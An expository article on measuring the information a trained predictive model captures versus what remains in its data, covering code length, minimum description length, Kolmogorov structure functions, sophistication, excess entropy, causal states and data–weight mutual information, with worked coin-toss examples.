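# The information a trained model captures and the information left in its training data

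## Prediction, code length and the two parts of a description

A predictive model is a computer program that assigns probabilities to what comes next, such as the next word of a text, the next pixel of an image, or the next toss of a coin. Training adjusts the model's numerical parameters (the weights, in a neural network) so that it assigns higher probability to the training data. Any large data set contains regularities that training can pick up, such as the spelling and grammar of English text, as well as detail that stays unpredictable however long training runs, such as the serial number on a receipt.

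After training, the model contains some of the information in its training data, and someone with the model would still need the rest to recover the data exactly. Here, captured information means the part in the model, and residual information means the rest. Both are measured in bits, using information theory, which began with Shannon (1948), *A Mathematical Theory of Communication*.

### Probability as code length

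Suppose a sender wants to transmit a sequence of symbols as 0s and 1s, and has agreed with the receiver on a codeword for each symbol. Hansen and Yu, in *Model Selection and the Principle of Minimum Description Length*, give an example with three symbols, a, b and c, which have probabilities 1/2, 1/4 and 1/4 and codewords 0, 10 and 11. No codeword is the beginning of another, so the receiver needs no separators, and the string 0001110 can only be decoded as aaacb. The most common symbol takes one bit and the other two take two bits each. Each codeword's length is log2(1/p), where p is the symbol's probability.

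The match holds beyond this example. Short codewords are scarce (there are two of length one and four of length two), so using one for some outcome leaves longer codewords for the others. The Kraft inequality states that a code in which no codeword begins another can have lengths L(x) if and only if the sum of 2^(−L(x)) over all outcomes is at most 1. The numbers 2^(−L(x)) therefore behave like probabilities. Any probability distribution yields a code in which the codeword for outcome x has log2(1/p(x)) bits, rounded up, and any such code yields a distribution. Grünwald (2004) calls this correspondence the most important observation in *A Tutorial Introduction to the Minimum Description Length Principle*. The rounding hardly matters, because a sender can encode a long sequence as a single outcome and lose at most one bit in total.

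Entropy is the average code length under the true probabilities:

$$H = \sum_x p(x)\log_2\frac{1}{p(x)}$$

The three-symbol source has an entropy of 1.5 bits per symbol, a fair coin 1 bit per toss, and a coin that lands heads 70% of the time about 0.881 bits per toss. No code can use fewer bits on average. Shannon estimated that ordinary English is about 50% redundant, counting only structure that spans up to about eight letters. This means that the language determines roughly half of what a person writes, and the writer chooses the rest. One of his methods was to delete letters from a passage and see whether a reader could restore them.

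Entropy is the average code length when the code fits the source. If tosses of the 70% coin are encoded with a code built for a coin that lands heads 90% of the time, each head takes 0.152 bits and each tail 3.32 bits. The average is 1.103 bits per toss, which is more than the 1 bit needed to write down each toss directly. This average, the code length when the data come from one distribution and the code from another, is the cross-entropy. Its excess over the entropy, here 0.222 bits per toss, is the KL divergence (Kullback–Leibler divergence), which is zero when the two distributions agree and positive otherwise. A code built for a fair coin has a KL divergence of only 0.119 bits per toss on the same source, so here assuming no bias gives a shorter average code than overestimating the bias.

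Mutual information is the average number of bits that knowing one quantity saves in describing another. Suppose a machine copies the result of a fair coin toss correctly 90% of the time. Describing the copy takes 1 bit on average for someone who doesn't know the toss, and 0.469 bits, the entropy of a 90/10 event, for someone who does. The mutual information between toss and copy is therefore 0.531 bits. Shannon proved that knowing one quantity never raises the average uncertainty about another, so mutual information is never negative. The mutual information between a training set and the trained weights is one candidate for the captured information, provided we treat the training set as a random draw.

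### Held-out loss as entropy plus KL divergence

A language model handles text as a sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words). Its loss on each token is log2(1/p) bits, where p is the probability it gave to the token that came next. Software often uses natural logarithms instead, and dividing by 0.693 converts the result to bits. The probabilities of successive tokens multiply, so their losses add up to the code length of the whole text. Held-out loss is the model's average code length per token on new data from the same source as its training data.

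Arithmetic coding can compress a text to nearly this length. It starts with the interval from 0 to 1 and shrinks it with each symbol, in proportion to the symbol's probability. *Language Modeling Is Compression* (Delétang, Ruoss and colleagues, 2023) illustrates this with the word AIXI. The letter A, with probability 0.45, narrows the interval to 0 to 0.45, and the letter I, with probability 0.6, narrows it to 0.09 to 0.36. The final interval's width equals the probability of the whole word. Any binary fraction that identifies this interval can serve as the code, and a narrower interval needs more digits. *Language Modeling is Monotone Compression* (Mazor, Morgan and Pass, 2026) puts the overhead at no more than 2 bits for a text of any length. Training a language model to lower its loss is therefore the same optimisation as training it to produce smaller files.

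Write D(x) for the true probability of a text x and M(x) for the model's. Multiplying and dividing by D(x) inside the logarithm splits the expected loss in two:

$$\mathbb{E}_{x\sim D}\left[\log_2\frac{1}{M(x)}\right] = \mathbb{E}_{x\sim D}\left[\log_2\frac{1}{D(x)}\right] + \mathbb{E}_{x\sim D}\left[\log_2\frac{D(x)}{M(x)}\right]$$

The first term on the right is the entropy of the source, which no predictor can go below. The second is the KL divergence between source and model, which better training could in principle remove.

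For a known source, this separates noise from structure the model has yet to learn. For real text nobody knows D, so an experimenter observes only the sum. For example, a perfect model of a fair coin has a held-out loss of 1 bit per toss. A model that treats the 70% coin as fair has the same loss, but 0.119 bits of it come from structure the model has yet to learn.

Any good predictor gives a good compressor, but Mazor and colleagues prove that the reverse holds in general only for compressors that preserve the ordering of their inputs. They assume that one-way functions exist (functions that are easy to compute but hard to invert, on which much of cryptography rests). Under that assumption, they construct a source and a fast compressor whose average output length equals the source's entropy, yet every efficient next-token predictor for that source has an excess loss that grows at least in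 proportion to the length of the text.

### A description in two parts

Entropy is a property of a source, whereas a data set is one fixed string. *From Entropy to Epiplexity* (Finzi, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) points out that a fair coin is exactly as likely to produce a run of all 1s as a jumbled sequence of the same length, so both have the same code length. Kolmogorov complexity does not depend on probabilities. It is the length of the shortest program that outputs a given string and then halts. Grünwald compares strings of 10,000 binary digits. One repeats 0001 2,500 times, and a one-line loop can print it. Another comes from tossing a fair coin, and almost certainly no program can print it that is much shorter than one containing the whole string. A third is irregular but has about four times as many 0s as 1s, and a code that exploits this proportion compresses it to about 7,200 bits.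 Switching programming languages changes the length of the shortest program by at most a constant that does not depend on the string.

No algorithm computes Kolmogorov complexity in general, so practical methods look for short descriptions in a narrower set, usually a family of probability models. The receiver must then have the model too, and leaving it out of the count can make a description look shorter than it is. Grünwald notes that anyone who has seen the data can design a code that gives that exact data set the one-digit codeword 1. The encoded data are then one digit long, but only because all their information has moved into the code.

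A two-part code closes the loophole by charging for both steps. The sender first transmits a model and then the data, encoded with the model's help, at a total length of

$$L(\text{model}) + L(\text{data given model})$$

Rissanen (1978), in *Modeling by Shortest Data Description*, proposed choosing the model that gives the shortest description of the observed data, which is the minimum description length (MDL) principle. Grünwald's standard illustration is fitting a curve to n points on a graph. A straight line takes few bits to describe but leaves large errors to encode. Some polynomial of degree n − 1 passes through every point and leaves no errors, but its n coefficients must be encoded. The total description is usually shortest for a curve between these extremes that fits the points well but not exactly.

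In his foreword to Grünwald's *The Minimum Description Length Principle* (2007), Rissanen describes the aim as a good explanation of the data, without claiming that the model estimates a "true" mechanism behind them. On this view, noise is what remains to be encoded once the model is given, measured in bits. Noise is therefore relative to the model, and nobody can rule out that another model would compress it considerably.

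### A thousand coin tosses

A sender transmits a record of 1,000 coin tosses, 700 of them heads, to a receiver who knows only the number of tosses. At one bit per toss, the record takes 1,000 bits. If both already knew that the probability of heads was 0.7, each head would take log2(1/0.7) = 0.515 bits and each tail log2(1/0.3) = 1.737 bits. The heads would then take about 360 bits and the tails about 521, or about 881 in total.

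The sender still has to state the bias, but a grid of values about 1/√n apart is precise enough. The number of heads in 1,000 tosses of the same coin typically varies by about 15 from run to run, so the record is not enough to distinguish coins whose biases differ by a percentage point. For n = 1,000 the grid has about 32 values, and it takes 5 bits to pick one. In general it takes half of log2 n bits. Rounding the bias to the nearest grid point lengthens the second part by less than one bit. The table covers other precisions.

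| What the sender transmits as the model | Model (bits) | Tosses given the model (bits) | Total (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| The bias, as either 1/4 or 3/4 | 1 | 891 | 892 |
| The bias, as one of 32 values | 5 | 881 | 886 |
| The bias, to 32 binary digits | 32 | 881 | 913 |
| The whole record | 1,000 | 0 | 1,000 |

The split between the two parts is somewhat less definite than the total. The sender could instead transmit the exact number of heads, which takes about 10 bits because there are 1,001 possibilities, and then specify which of the sequences with exactly 700 heads occurred, which takes about 876 bits. The total is again 886, but 5 bits have moved from the description of the tosses to the description of the model. Those 5 bits give the fine digits of the count (700 rather than 703, say), which are accidents of this run and carry almost no information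 about the coin.

A harder objection is that somebody has to choose the model's code. If sender and receiver had agreed beforehand on a list of biases with 0.7 at the top, describing the model would have taken about 1 bit. Grünwald treats this arbitrariness as the main defect of the simple two-part method, and Rissanen's later work replaced that method with a single code for a whole family of models, chosen to minimize the worst-case excess length. For well-behaved families with k parameters and plenty of data, the model's share is still about k/2 × log2 n bits, plus a term that does not grow with n. Roos, in *Minimum Description Length Principle*, stresses that modern MDL goes well beyond that formula. The formula would be a poor guide to a neural network anyway, whose billions of weights are unlike a few well-determined parameters.

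### Model length, saving and residual

People use "what the model learned" for any of three numbers, which the coin keeps well apart:

- the length of the model, about 5 bits;
- the saving against a literal record, about 119 bits (114 after paying for the model);
- the residual, about 881 bits.

In the coin example, the captured information is the 5 bits of the model. Rissanen's *Stochastic Complexity and Modeling* describes the model that gives the shortest code as containing all the statistical information that the chosen class of models can extract from the data. Here that information is one coarse number, and the saving measures how useful the number is for compressing this particular record. With 10,000 tosses and 7,000 heads, the model would grow to about 6.6 bits, while the saving would grow tenfold to about 1,187 bits. With 500 heads out of 1,000, a 5-bit model would save nothing,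 so a model's length does not determine how much it saves.

The residual depends on the family of models as well as on the data. Hansen and Yu showed this by encoding whether the daily return of the Dow Jones index was higher or lower than the day before, over 6,429 trading days. Rises made up 49.49% of the record, so a biased-coin model could not compress it, and the two-part code took 6,441 bits, 12 more than the literal record. Under that model, the whole record was noise. But rises and falls tended to alternate, and a model whose probabilities depended on the previous day's direction reduced the length to 6,181 bits. Its code re-estimated the probabilities from past days, so it did not need to state the model separately. About 250 bits of what had looked like noise under the first model were therefore structure.

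### Why file size and training loss measure neither side

The size of a trained model's file looks like a natural value for L(model). *Compression Represents Intelligence Linearly* (2024) notes that a receiver needs the weights to decode the data, so strictly their bits belong in the count. Delétang and colleagues included them when they tested Llama 2, a Meta language model with 7 billion parameters. The model compressed the first billion bytes of English Wikipedia to 8.9% of their size, but adding its weights, at two bytes each, raised the figure to 1,408.9%. A network of 3.2 million parameters, which they trained on the first tenth of the same text, reached 17.7% with its weights included.

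The calculation correctly shows that Llama 2 is an absurdly inefficient way to send that one gigabyte, but it doesn't show that Llama 2 captured 14 gigabytes of information. Storing each weight in four bytes would double the file size without changing any predictions, and an untrained network takes up as much space as a trained one of the same design. Qiu, Finzi and colleagues (2026) add in *Requential Coding* that a model with billions of parameters must be highly compressible if it was trained from a random start on only a few data points, even though the usual methods of shrinking weights would not find the short description. File size is therefore an upper limit on the model's description length, and often a very loose one.

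Training loss multiplied by the size of the data set gives L(data given model) for the model in hand, but it leaves out the length of the model's own description, so it can be made as small as one likes. Grünwald's example is a model that predicts each symbol from all the symbols before it. With enough parameters, it assigns the observed sequence probability 1, and the training loss is zero. The last row of the coin table shows this case, where the model contains a copy of the tosses but the tosses are no more predictable than before.

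Even a model with a single parameter can encode its training data in fewer bits than fresh data. Suppose the coin's true bias was 0.68 and the run of 700 heads was slightly lucky. The fitted model, at 0.7, encodes its own 1,000 tosses in 881 bits, but would need about 906 on average for a fresh 1,000. Just over 1 of the extra 25 bits is KL divergence, which comes from having the bias slightly wrong. The rest arise because the training tosses happened to be more lopsided than the coin's true bias.

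## Structure and randomness in the data itself

In the coin example, the split between structure and noise depended on which family of models the sender had chosen, and the Dow Jones record contained about 250 bits more structure under one family than under another. In the early 1970s the Soviet mathematician Andrei Kolmogorov proposed removing this dependence by allowing every model that a computer program can describe. The split would then depend only on the data, not on any learner. His only written record of the idea is an abstract of a few lines. *Kolmogorov's Structure Functions and Model Selection*, by Vereshchagin and Vitányi, reprints the abstract and develops it into a full theory. The theory determines how long the whole description must be, but it needs a convention to decide which part of the description is structure and which is noise.

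### A finite set as a model

Kolmogorov's models are finite sets of strings. To describe a string x, the sender picks a set S that contains x, transmits the shortest program that lists every member of S and halts, and then states x's position in the list. The program takes K(S) bits and the position takes log2|S| bits, where |S| is the number of strings in the set. This is a two-part code, and no code can beat the shortest program for x, whose length is K(x), by more than a constant:

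$$K(x) \le K(S) + \log_2|S| + \text{constant}$$

A set is equivalent to a probability distribution that makes all its members equally likely. For example, the set of all records of 1,000 tosses with exactly 700 heads expresses the coin's bias. Vereshchagin and Vitányi show that using general probability distributions instead of sets changes the results by at most a term proportional to the logarithm of the string's length.

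The table applies this to the record of 1,000 tosses with 700 heads, leaving out the few bits of fixed program text. The figures hold if the receiver knows the number of tosses and the record has no regularity beyond its proportion of heads, which is true of almost every record a coin produces.

| Set containing the record | K(S) (bits) | log2 of set size (bits) | Total (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|
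| All records of 1,000 tosses | 0 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| All records with 700 heads | 10 | 876 | 886 |
| One of 2^100 equal blocks of that set | 110 | 776 | 886 |
| One of 2^500 equal blocks of that set | 510 | 376 | 886 |
| The record alone | 886 | 0 | 886 |

*Algorithmic Statistics*, by Gács, Tromp and Vitányi, calls a set optimal if its total equals K(x), up to a constant. The shortest program for an optimal set is an algorithmic sufficient statistic. The term comes from classical statistics, where a sufficient statistic is a summary of a sample that keeps all the sample's information about an unknown parameter, as the number of heads does for a coin's bias.

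An optimal set S has to meet two conditions. First, x must be a typical member, meaning that no description of x given S is much shorter than x's position in a list of S's members. Second, S must contain almost no information that is absent from x. Gács and colleagues show why typicality is not enough. Suppose y is a random string of 1,000 bits, S is the set of all strings that have a 0 wherever y has a 0, and x is picked at random from S. About a quarter of x's digits are 1s, so x has a description of about 811 bits. x is a typical member of S, but S takes 1,000 bits to describe, because describing S means describing y, and x's position takes another 500. Most of the information in S is about y and absent from x.

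### Why the total stays flat

The structure function records the best that models of each size can do. For a limit of α bits on the model, it is the smallest log2|S| among the sets that contain x:

$$h_x(\alpha) = \min_S\{\log_2|S| : x \in S,\ K(S) \le \alpha\}$$

For the coin record, it starts at 1,000 bits when α is 0 and drops to 876 when α reaches 10. After that, it falls by exactly one bit for each bit added to the model.

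The steady fall comes from repeatedly halving an optimal set. If we list the set's members in order and cut the list into two equal halves, naming the half that contains x adds one bit to the model and takes one bit off x's position. The total stays the same, and we can repeat the cut until x is the only member left. The last row of the table is therefore just as short a description as the second, even though its model contains all 876 bits of accidental detail.

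Length does not distinguish among the optimal sets, so the theory uses the one with the smallest K(S). Its shortest program is the minimal sufficient statistic. Vereshchagin and Vitányi identify that program's length with the meaningful information in x and treat the rest, 876 bits here, as noise. Models to the left of this corner in the curve underfit, and models to the right overfit, using every extra bit to describe noise.

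One reason to prefer the smallest model is that a second record with 700 heads would belong to the 10-bit set but almost certainly not to the 110-bit one, so only the smaller model describes anything beyond this record. The preference is sensible, but it comes from outside Kolmogorov's theory, which deals with a single string.

The corner's position is also somewhat imprecise. Stating the coin's bias instead of the exact number of heads moves 5 bits from the model to the residual, but the theory is accurate only to within a multiple of log2 n, so its definitions don't distinguish these two versions. For a coin, this margin is as large as the model, so the definitions are informative only about structure that takes many more bits than the margin to describe.

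To the left of the corner, the curve measures how much structure a model has missed. Take the alternating string 0101… of 1,000 digits and the set of all 1,000-digit strings. Stating the string's position takes 1,000 bits, although a tiny program could print it, so it is a very untypical member. The randomness deficiency of x in S is the gap between the two lengths, log2|S| − K(x|S), where K(x|S) is the length of the shortest program that prints x when it has S as input. Vereshchagin and Vitányi's main theorem is that the smallest deficiency any model of at most α bits can reach equals

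$$h_x(\alpha) + \alpha - K(x)$$

up to logarithmic terms. In words, the excess of the two-part total over its minimum equals the structure that the best model of that size leaves out. The shortest two-part description therefore also gives the best-fitting model, even if the process that produced the data is not among the candidates. This holds for every individual string, whereas the guarantees of ordinary statistics hold on average or with high probability.

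They also prove that the curve can take essentially any shape that the constraints allow. For example, two 1,000-bit strings can have different curves even though the shortest program for each is 500 bits long. If the first string is 500 random bits followed by 500 zeros, a model of a few bits ("the second half is all zeros") reduces the total to about 500. The second could be one of the strings that *Some properties of antistochastic strings* (2014) studies. For such a string, no model much shorter than 500 bits does better than the model that allows every 1,000-bit string, so the total stays near 1,000 until the model is long enough to encode the whole string.

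### Sophistication and effective complexity

Sophistication is the usual name for the length of the smallest adequate model. Koppel, in *Complexity, Depth, and Sophistication*, describes it as a formal version of the amount of planning that went into constructing the string. For finite strings, Antunes, Bauwens and colleagues (2013), in *Sophistication vs Logical Depth*, use a definition in which the model is a program p that turns an input d into x:

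$$\mathrm{soph}_c(x) = \min\{|p| : p(d)=x \text{ for some } d,\ |p|+|d| \le K(x)+c\}$$

Here |p| and |d| are lengths in bits, and the tolerance c is the number of bits by which the two-part description may exceed the shortest one. The program p must also halt on every input, including inputs unrelated to x.

Without that condition, p could be a general-purpose interpreter and d the shortest program for x, so every string would have the same tiny sophistication and the definition would be useless. Gács and colleagues find a similar problem with sets. If a program may describe a set by listing its members without ever signaling that the list is complete, then the set of all strings with complexity at most k is an optimal model for every string of complexity k, and describing it takes only the number k. The opening digits of π would then share a model with many short random strings.

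With the condition in place, a string of zeros and a string of coin tosses both have a sophistication near zero. The zeros are simple, and "any string of this length" is already an adequate model of the coin tosses. Antunes and colleagues contrast a random string of n bits with a string of 2^n − 1 bits that records whether each program shorter than n bits eventually halts. Both have a complexity of about n. The halting record can be computed from the number of programs that halt, which takes at most n bits to write down. Run all the programs in parallel until that many have stopped, and the rest will never halt. Yet the halting record has a lot of complicated structure, while the random string has none.

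The physicists Gell-Mann and Lloyd (2003) reached a similar idea by another route. They define the effective complexity of an entity as "the length of a highly compressed description of its regularities." In Ay, Müller and Szkoła (2008), in *Effective Complexity and its Relation to Logical Depth*, this becomes a precise definition with a probability distribution E as the model. The total information of E is K(E) + H(E), where H(E) is its entropy. A good theory of x must satisfy two requirements:

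- its total information exceeds K(x) by no more than a fixed allowance;
- x is a typical outcome, with a probability not much below 2^(−H(E)).

The effective complexity of x is the smallest K(E) among the good theories. For the coin record, one good theory is "1,000 independent tosses with a bias near 0.7", which has about 5 bits of complexity and 881 of entropy. The distribution that gives the record itself probability 1 is also a good theory. Its complexity and entropy add up to the same total, but its entropy is zero, so we again have to choose between the theories by preferring the simplest. According to Antunes and colleagues, effective complexity and sophistication agree to within a multiple of the logarithm of the string's length.

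Strings with a high value on either measure exist. Gács and colleagues prove that for every length n there are strings whose smallest optimal set contains only the string itself and takes about n bits to describe. All the information in such a string is structure.

However, such strings are unlikely to arise by chance or through fast computation. In *Algorithmic statistics*, Vereshchagin and Shen (2016) consider a string drawn at random from a distribution P. The probability that its randomness deficiency under P exceeds c bits is at most 2^(−c). P is therefore an adequate model of nearly every string it generates, and if P is simple, those strings almost never have a long minimal model. Ay and colleagues show that once a string's effective complexity passes a certain threshold, computing it from a short description takes an astronomically long time. Vereshchagin and Shen consider it a philosophical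 question whether such strings occur in the real world.

### Objections to the single-string definitions

Some critics object to the tolerance c because a small change in it can greatly change a string's sophistication. Suppose a very short model brings the two-part total for some string within 20 bits of K(x), and only a model containing nearly the whole string brings it closer. The string is highly sophisticated with a tolerance of 10 bits and has almost no sophistication with a tolerance of 30. Antunes and colleagues prove that, for infinitely many strings, raising the tolerance from c to c plus a multiple of log c can lower sophistication by three quarters of the string's length. The size of that increase in tolerance does not depend on the length.

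They conclude that a string's sophistication is a function of c, and that no single value of it represents the string. The structure function already contains that whole curve. Those who want one number can use coarse sophistication, which adds the tolerance to the score and takes the minimum:

$$\mathrm{csoph}(x) = \min_c\{\mathrm{soph}_c(x) + c\}$$

The score then includes the tolerance, in bits, needed to reach a sudden drop. This also compresses the scale. For a string x of n bits, the set of all n-bit strings gives a score of about n − K(x), and the set containing only x gives about K(x). The string's score is at most about the smaller of the two, so no string can score much above n/2.

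These quantities are also uncomputable. We can at least approximate Kolmogorov complexity from above, because the length of any program that prints x is an upper bound on K(x), and a longer search can lower this bound but never raise it. Sophistication can't be approximated this way. A model counts as adequate only if its total description length is close to K(x), so finding a shorter program can disqualify a model that had seemed adequate. *Quantifying the Rise and Fall of Complexity in Closed Systems* (2014), which tracks the complexity of a simulated cup of coffee as cream mixes into it, attributes the difficulty to two coupled searches, one over models and one over ways to specify x given the model. Bauwens proves that even coarse sophistication has no computable approximation that converges from above or from below, even when a very large error is allowed.

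Vereshchagin and Vitányi describe a procedure for choosing a model that runs all programs in parallel and keeps whichever model has given the shortest total description so far. The choice changes only finitely many times, so the procedure eventually settles on a model that is nearly the best. Nobody can tell when it has settled or compute how well the model fits. Vereshchagin and Vitányi call their results "pristine truths that hold in a platonic world" and offer them as a guide for more practical model classes. Vereshchagin and Shen see a big gap between this theory and machine learning, which sometimes works well without any theoretical reason.

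Chaitin's incompleteness theorem limits what can be proved about a string's complexity, rather than what can be computed. Given a system of axioms and a number L, a program can go through every proof the axioms permit until it finds a proof that some particular string has complexity greater than L, then print that string. The program contains only the axioms, L and a few instructions, so for a large enough L it is shorter than L bits. If it found such a proof, a program shorter than L bits would have printed a string that no program of L bits or fewer can print, so no such proof exists. According to *Lecture Notes on Algorithmic Information Theory* (2025), for example, the overwhelming majority of 6,000-bit strings have a complexity above 5,000, but ZFC, the standard axioms of mathematics, cannot prove this for any of them.

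A highly sophisticated string must also have high complexity, so nobody can prove that any particular string is highly sophisticated. Finzi and colleagues put the limit on provable sophistication at no more than a few thousand bits on typical machines, far below the terabytes of information they attribute to frontier AI models. The theorem doesn't affect the proofs that highly sophisticated strings exist, since those don't identify a particular string. It does obstruct the obvious way of proving that a complex string has low sophistication, because showing that a small model is adequate normally requires showing that the string has no much shorter description. A string drawn at random from a simple set almost certainly has that set as an adequate model, but applying this result requires knowing where the string came from.

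McAllister, in *Effective Complexity as a Measure of Information Content*, objects that a string has no unique effective complexity. He argues that for a data set with a physical meaning, the value depends on the investigators' cognitive and practical interests. For a string with no physical interpretation, the value is close to zero, equal to the full Kolmogorov complexity, or arbitrary, depending on the extra criterion used to pick out the regular part.

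The second half of this argument matches the flat stretch of the total almost exactly. The simplest optimal set gives nearly zero structure for the strings one usually meets, the set containing only the string gives K(x), and one can choose any value in between. Gács and colleagues make a similar concession about physical data, observing that the relevant information in a painting could be the image, the brush strokes or finer detail, depending on what interests the viewer.

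A reply, *Effective Complexity* (2020), accepts that the value is not unique but argues that a well-defined context would determine it, and that the number would then reflect the investigation as well as the object. This seems right as far as it goes, but it gives up the original hope that the data alone would be enough to separate structure from randomness. McAllister's conclusion that the concept is unsuitable as a measure is harder to accept. Taking the smallest model is one clear rule that anybody can apply to any string, and "close to zero" is a reasonable answer for a record of coin tosses. The rule also assigns very high values to some strings, even if nobody can give an example.

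All these definitions allow programs unlimited running time, so they count the output of a pseudorandom generator as simple, even though it looks like pure noise to any observer without the seed. Epiplexity, covered in a later section, addresses this problem by limiting running time.

### Excess entropy of a source

A source that produces endless data is easier to analyze than a single string, because its probabilities determine what is unpredictable. *Effective complexity of stationary process realizations* (2010) concludes that, under fairly mild conditions, long, typical outputs of a stationary source (one whose statistics do not change over time) have low effective complexity. The single-string measures therefore barely distinguish one stationary source from another, which is another reason to study the source instead. In *Predictability, complexity and learning*, Bialek, Nemenman and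 Tishby argue that our intuitive idea of complexity is about the underlying process and does not correspond directly to the description length of an output.

A standard example is the golden mean process. It generates 0s and 1s with equal probability, except that after a 0 it always generates a 1, so two 0s never occur in a row. The name comes from the number of permitted sequences, which grows by a factor that approaches the golden ratio with each added symbol. Every 0 follows a 1, and the process generates a 0 after half of the 1s, so 1s are twice as common as 0s.

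The entropy rate is the average number of bits per symbol needed by a predictor that knows the whole past. The next symbol takes no bits after a 0 and one bit after a 1. Since two thirds of the symbols are 1s, the entropy rate is 2/3 bit per symbol.

Now suppose that an observer knows the rules but has not seen any earlier symbols. The first symbol is a 1 with probability 2/3, so it takes 0.918 bits on average. The possible pairs are 01, 10 and 11, each with probability 1/3, and a pair takes log2 3 = 1.585 bits. Each further symbol adds 2/3 bit, so a block of L symbols takes

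$$H(L) = 0.252 + \tfrac{2}{3}L \text{ bits}$$

For most sources, the entropy of a block is a linear function of its length L only in the limit of long blocks. *Regularities Unseen, Randomness Observed* writes this line as E + hL, where h is the entropy rate and the intercept E is the excess entropy. E is the total number of extra bits needed because the description starts without context. It also equals the mutual information between the source's entire past and its entire future, which is the number of bits by which knowing the past shortens a description of the future. For the golden mean process, E is log2 3 − 4/3, or about 0.252 bits.

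Tosses of a coin with any known bias have an excess entropy of zero, because earlier tosses do not help predict later ones. A source that strictly alternates between 0 and 1 has an entropy rate of zero and an excess entropy of one bit, because the only uncertainty is which symbol came first. Like the sophistication of a string, excess entropy is therefore low for both pure noise and simple repetition.

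### Statistical complexity and causal states

A predictor of the golden mean process needs some memory, and the amount it needs is another measure of structure. The physicist James Crutchfield and his colleagues founded the field of computational mechanics on this idea. Its basic concept is the causal state, which *The Origins of Computational Mechanics* (2017) defines as a set of histories that all give the same probabilities for everything that comes next. Knowing which causal state the source is in is enough to predict as well as possible, and merging two different states would make some predictions worse.

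The golden mean process has two causal states. One contains every history that ends in 0, after which a 1 is certain, and the other contains every history that ends in 1. The statistical complexity is the entropy of the causal states, which is the average number of bits needed to record the current one. The states have probabilities 1/3 and 2/3, so the statistical complexity is log2 3 − 2/3, or about 0.918 bits.

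Shalizi and Crutchfield (1999), in *Computational Mechanics*, prove that the causal states are sufficient statistics of the past and the smallest representation compatible with accurate prediction. The states are also unique, and *Methods and Techniques of Complex Systems Science* describes any other optimal predictor as a disguised version of them. This is a stronger result than a single string allows, since its optimal sets range from the minimal one to the string itself. In a source, accidental details of the past do not help predict the future, so the smallest sufficient summary can leave them out without relying on taste. Someone still has to choose what to predict, which here is the entire future of the sequence.

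### Why memory exceeds shared information

A predictor of the golden mean process must store 0.918 bits of information about the past, although the past gives only 0.252 bits of information about the future. The first quantity is the process's statistical complexity, and the second is its excess entropy.

One can calculate the difference by inferring the current state from the symbols that follow. If the next symbol is a 0, which happens a third of the time, the source must have been in the state "last symbol 1". If the next symbol is a 1, which happens two thirds of the time, the last symbol is equally likely to have been a 0 or a 1, and later symbols don't help to decide. On average, 2/3 bit of the state's 0.918 bits therefore can't be recovered from future symbols, which leaves 0.252 bits that can. *Information Accessibility and Cryptic Processes* (2009) calls the hidden part crypticity.

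A predictor still has to store the hidden part. It must tell the two states apart before the next symbol arrives, since a 1 is certain in one state and has a 50% chance in the other. A 1 will often follow in both cases, but that becomes apparent only after the predictor has used its memory to make the prediction.

A related source, the even process, has the same entropy rate and statistical complexity as the golden mean process but no gap between its statistical complexity and its excess entropy. In this process, 1s always come in blocks of even length. After a 0 or a completed pair of 1s, the process produces either a 0 or a new pair with equal probability. It has two causal states, with probabilities 2/3 and 1/3, so its entropy rate is 2/3 bit and its statistical complexity is 0.918 bits. An observer can always determine the state from the future by counting the 1s up to the next 0 and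 seeing whether their number is even or odd. The crypticity is therefore zero, and the excess entropy is the full 0.918 bits.

The two processes also differ in how much context a predictor needs to reach the entropy rate. The table gives the average log loss on the next symbol, in bits, for a predictor that has the true model of the process but is given only the last few symbols.

| Symbols of context | Golden mean process | Even process |
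|---|---|---|
| None | 0.918 | 0.918 |
| One | 0.667 | 0.874 |
| Two | 0.667 | 0.792 |
| Unlimited | 0.667 | 0.667 |

In the golden mean process, one symbol of context is enough. In the even process, a run of 1s can be longer than any fixed window, and a predictor whose window does not include the start of the run cannot determine whether it is in the middle of a pair. With two symbols of context, the predictor would estimate the noise at 0.792 bits per symbol, of which 0.125 bits are structure it cannot detect. Summing the excess over 0.667 in each column, across all context lengths, gives the excess entropy again. A process with a large excess entropy therefore looks noisier than it is to a predictor with a short context.

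### Sources with unknown parameters

Excess entropy and statistical complexity are both calculated from known source probabilities. Neither includes the information needed to learn the rule that two 0s never occur together, although anyone modelling real data would have to learn it first. Predictive information, which Bialek, Nemenman and Tishby define as the mutual information between a stretch of past data and the future, can include this information.

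Take a coin with an unknown bias. Once the bias is known, past tosses say nothing about future ones, so the past is useful only for what it reveals about the bias. N tosses pin the bias down to within about 1/√N, which is worth half of log2 N bits. With K independent parameters, each contributes the same amount, and the predictive information grows as

$$I_{\text{pred}}(N) \approx \frac{K}{2}\log_2 N$$

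plus a term that does not grow (K is the number of parameters here, not a complexity). The model's share of a two-part code grows in the same way, because the bits worth stating about the parameters are the bits that the data can pin down. For 1,000 tosses, the formula gives 5 bits. The exact figure is about 4.4 bits if every bias was equally likely beforehand.

Bialek, Nemenman and Tishby distinguish three ways that predictive information can grow with the amount of data, N. It levels off when the source has a finite excess entropy and nothing is left to learn about it, as in the golden mean process with its rules known. It grows logarithmically when the number of parameters to learn is fixed. It grows as a power of N, but more slowly than N, when further data can reveal unlimited detail, for example when the unknown is a smooth curve of arbitrary shape. A neural network's loss curve, which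 falls as the network sees more data, is a practical measure related to these quantities.

In all three cases, the predictive part shrinks toward zero as a fraction of the data as the data grows. For the coin, it is about 5 bits out of 881 after a thousand tosses, and about 10 bits out of 881,000 after a million. They argue that non-predictive information is useless to an organism, so it makes sense to isolate the part that predicts.

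## Information stored in the weights

After training, a neural network retains information about its training data only in its weights. The size of the weights file is only a very loose upper limit on the information in them, and a better estimate requires a definition of that information. Existing definitions give very different results. For a toy model with one weight, fitted to 100 numbers, one definition gives about 6 bits and another gives more than 5,000.

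### Mutual information between data and weights

Let D be the training set, treated as a random draw, and let w be the trained weights. Their mutual information is

$$I(w;D) = H(w) - H(w\mid D)$$

Here H(w) is the entropy of the weights for someone who has not seen the training set, and H(w|D) is the entropy of the weights for someone who has. If training is deterministic, the same data always produce the same weights, so H(w|D) is zero and the mutual information equals the entropy of the weights. Training a neural network is deterministic only if the random starting weights and the order of the examples are fixed.

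A model of a coin might have a single weight, the fraction of heads in 1,000 tosses. If every bias was equally likely beforehand, all 1,001 possible counts of heads are equally likely, so the mutual information between the weight and the tosses is 9.97 bits. This total includes about 4.4 bits concerning the coin's bias and 5.6 bits concerning chance variation in these particular tosses.

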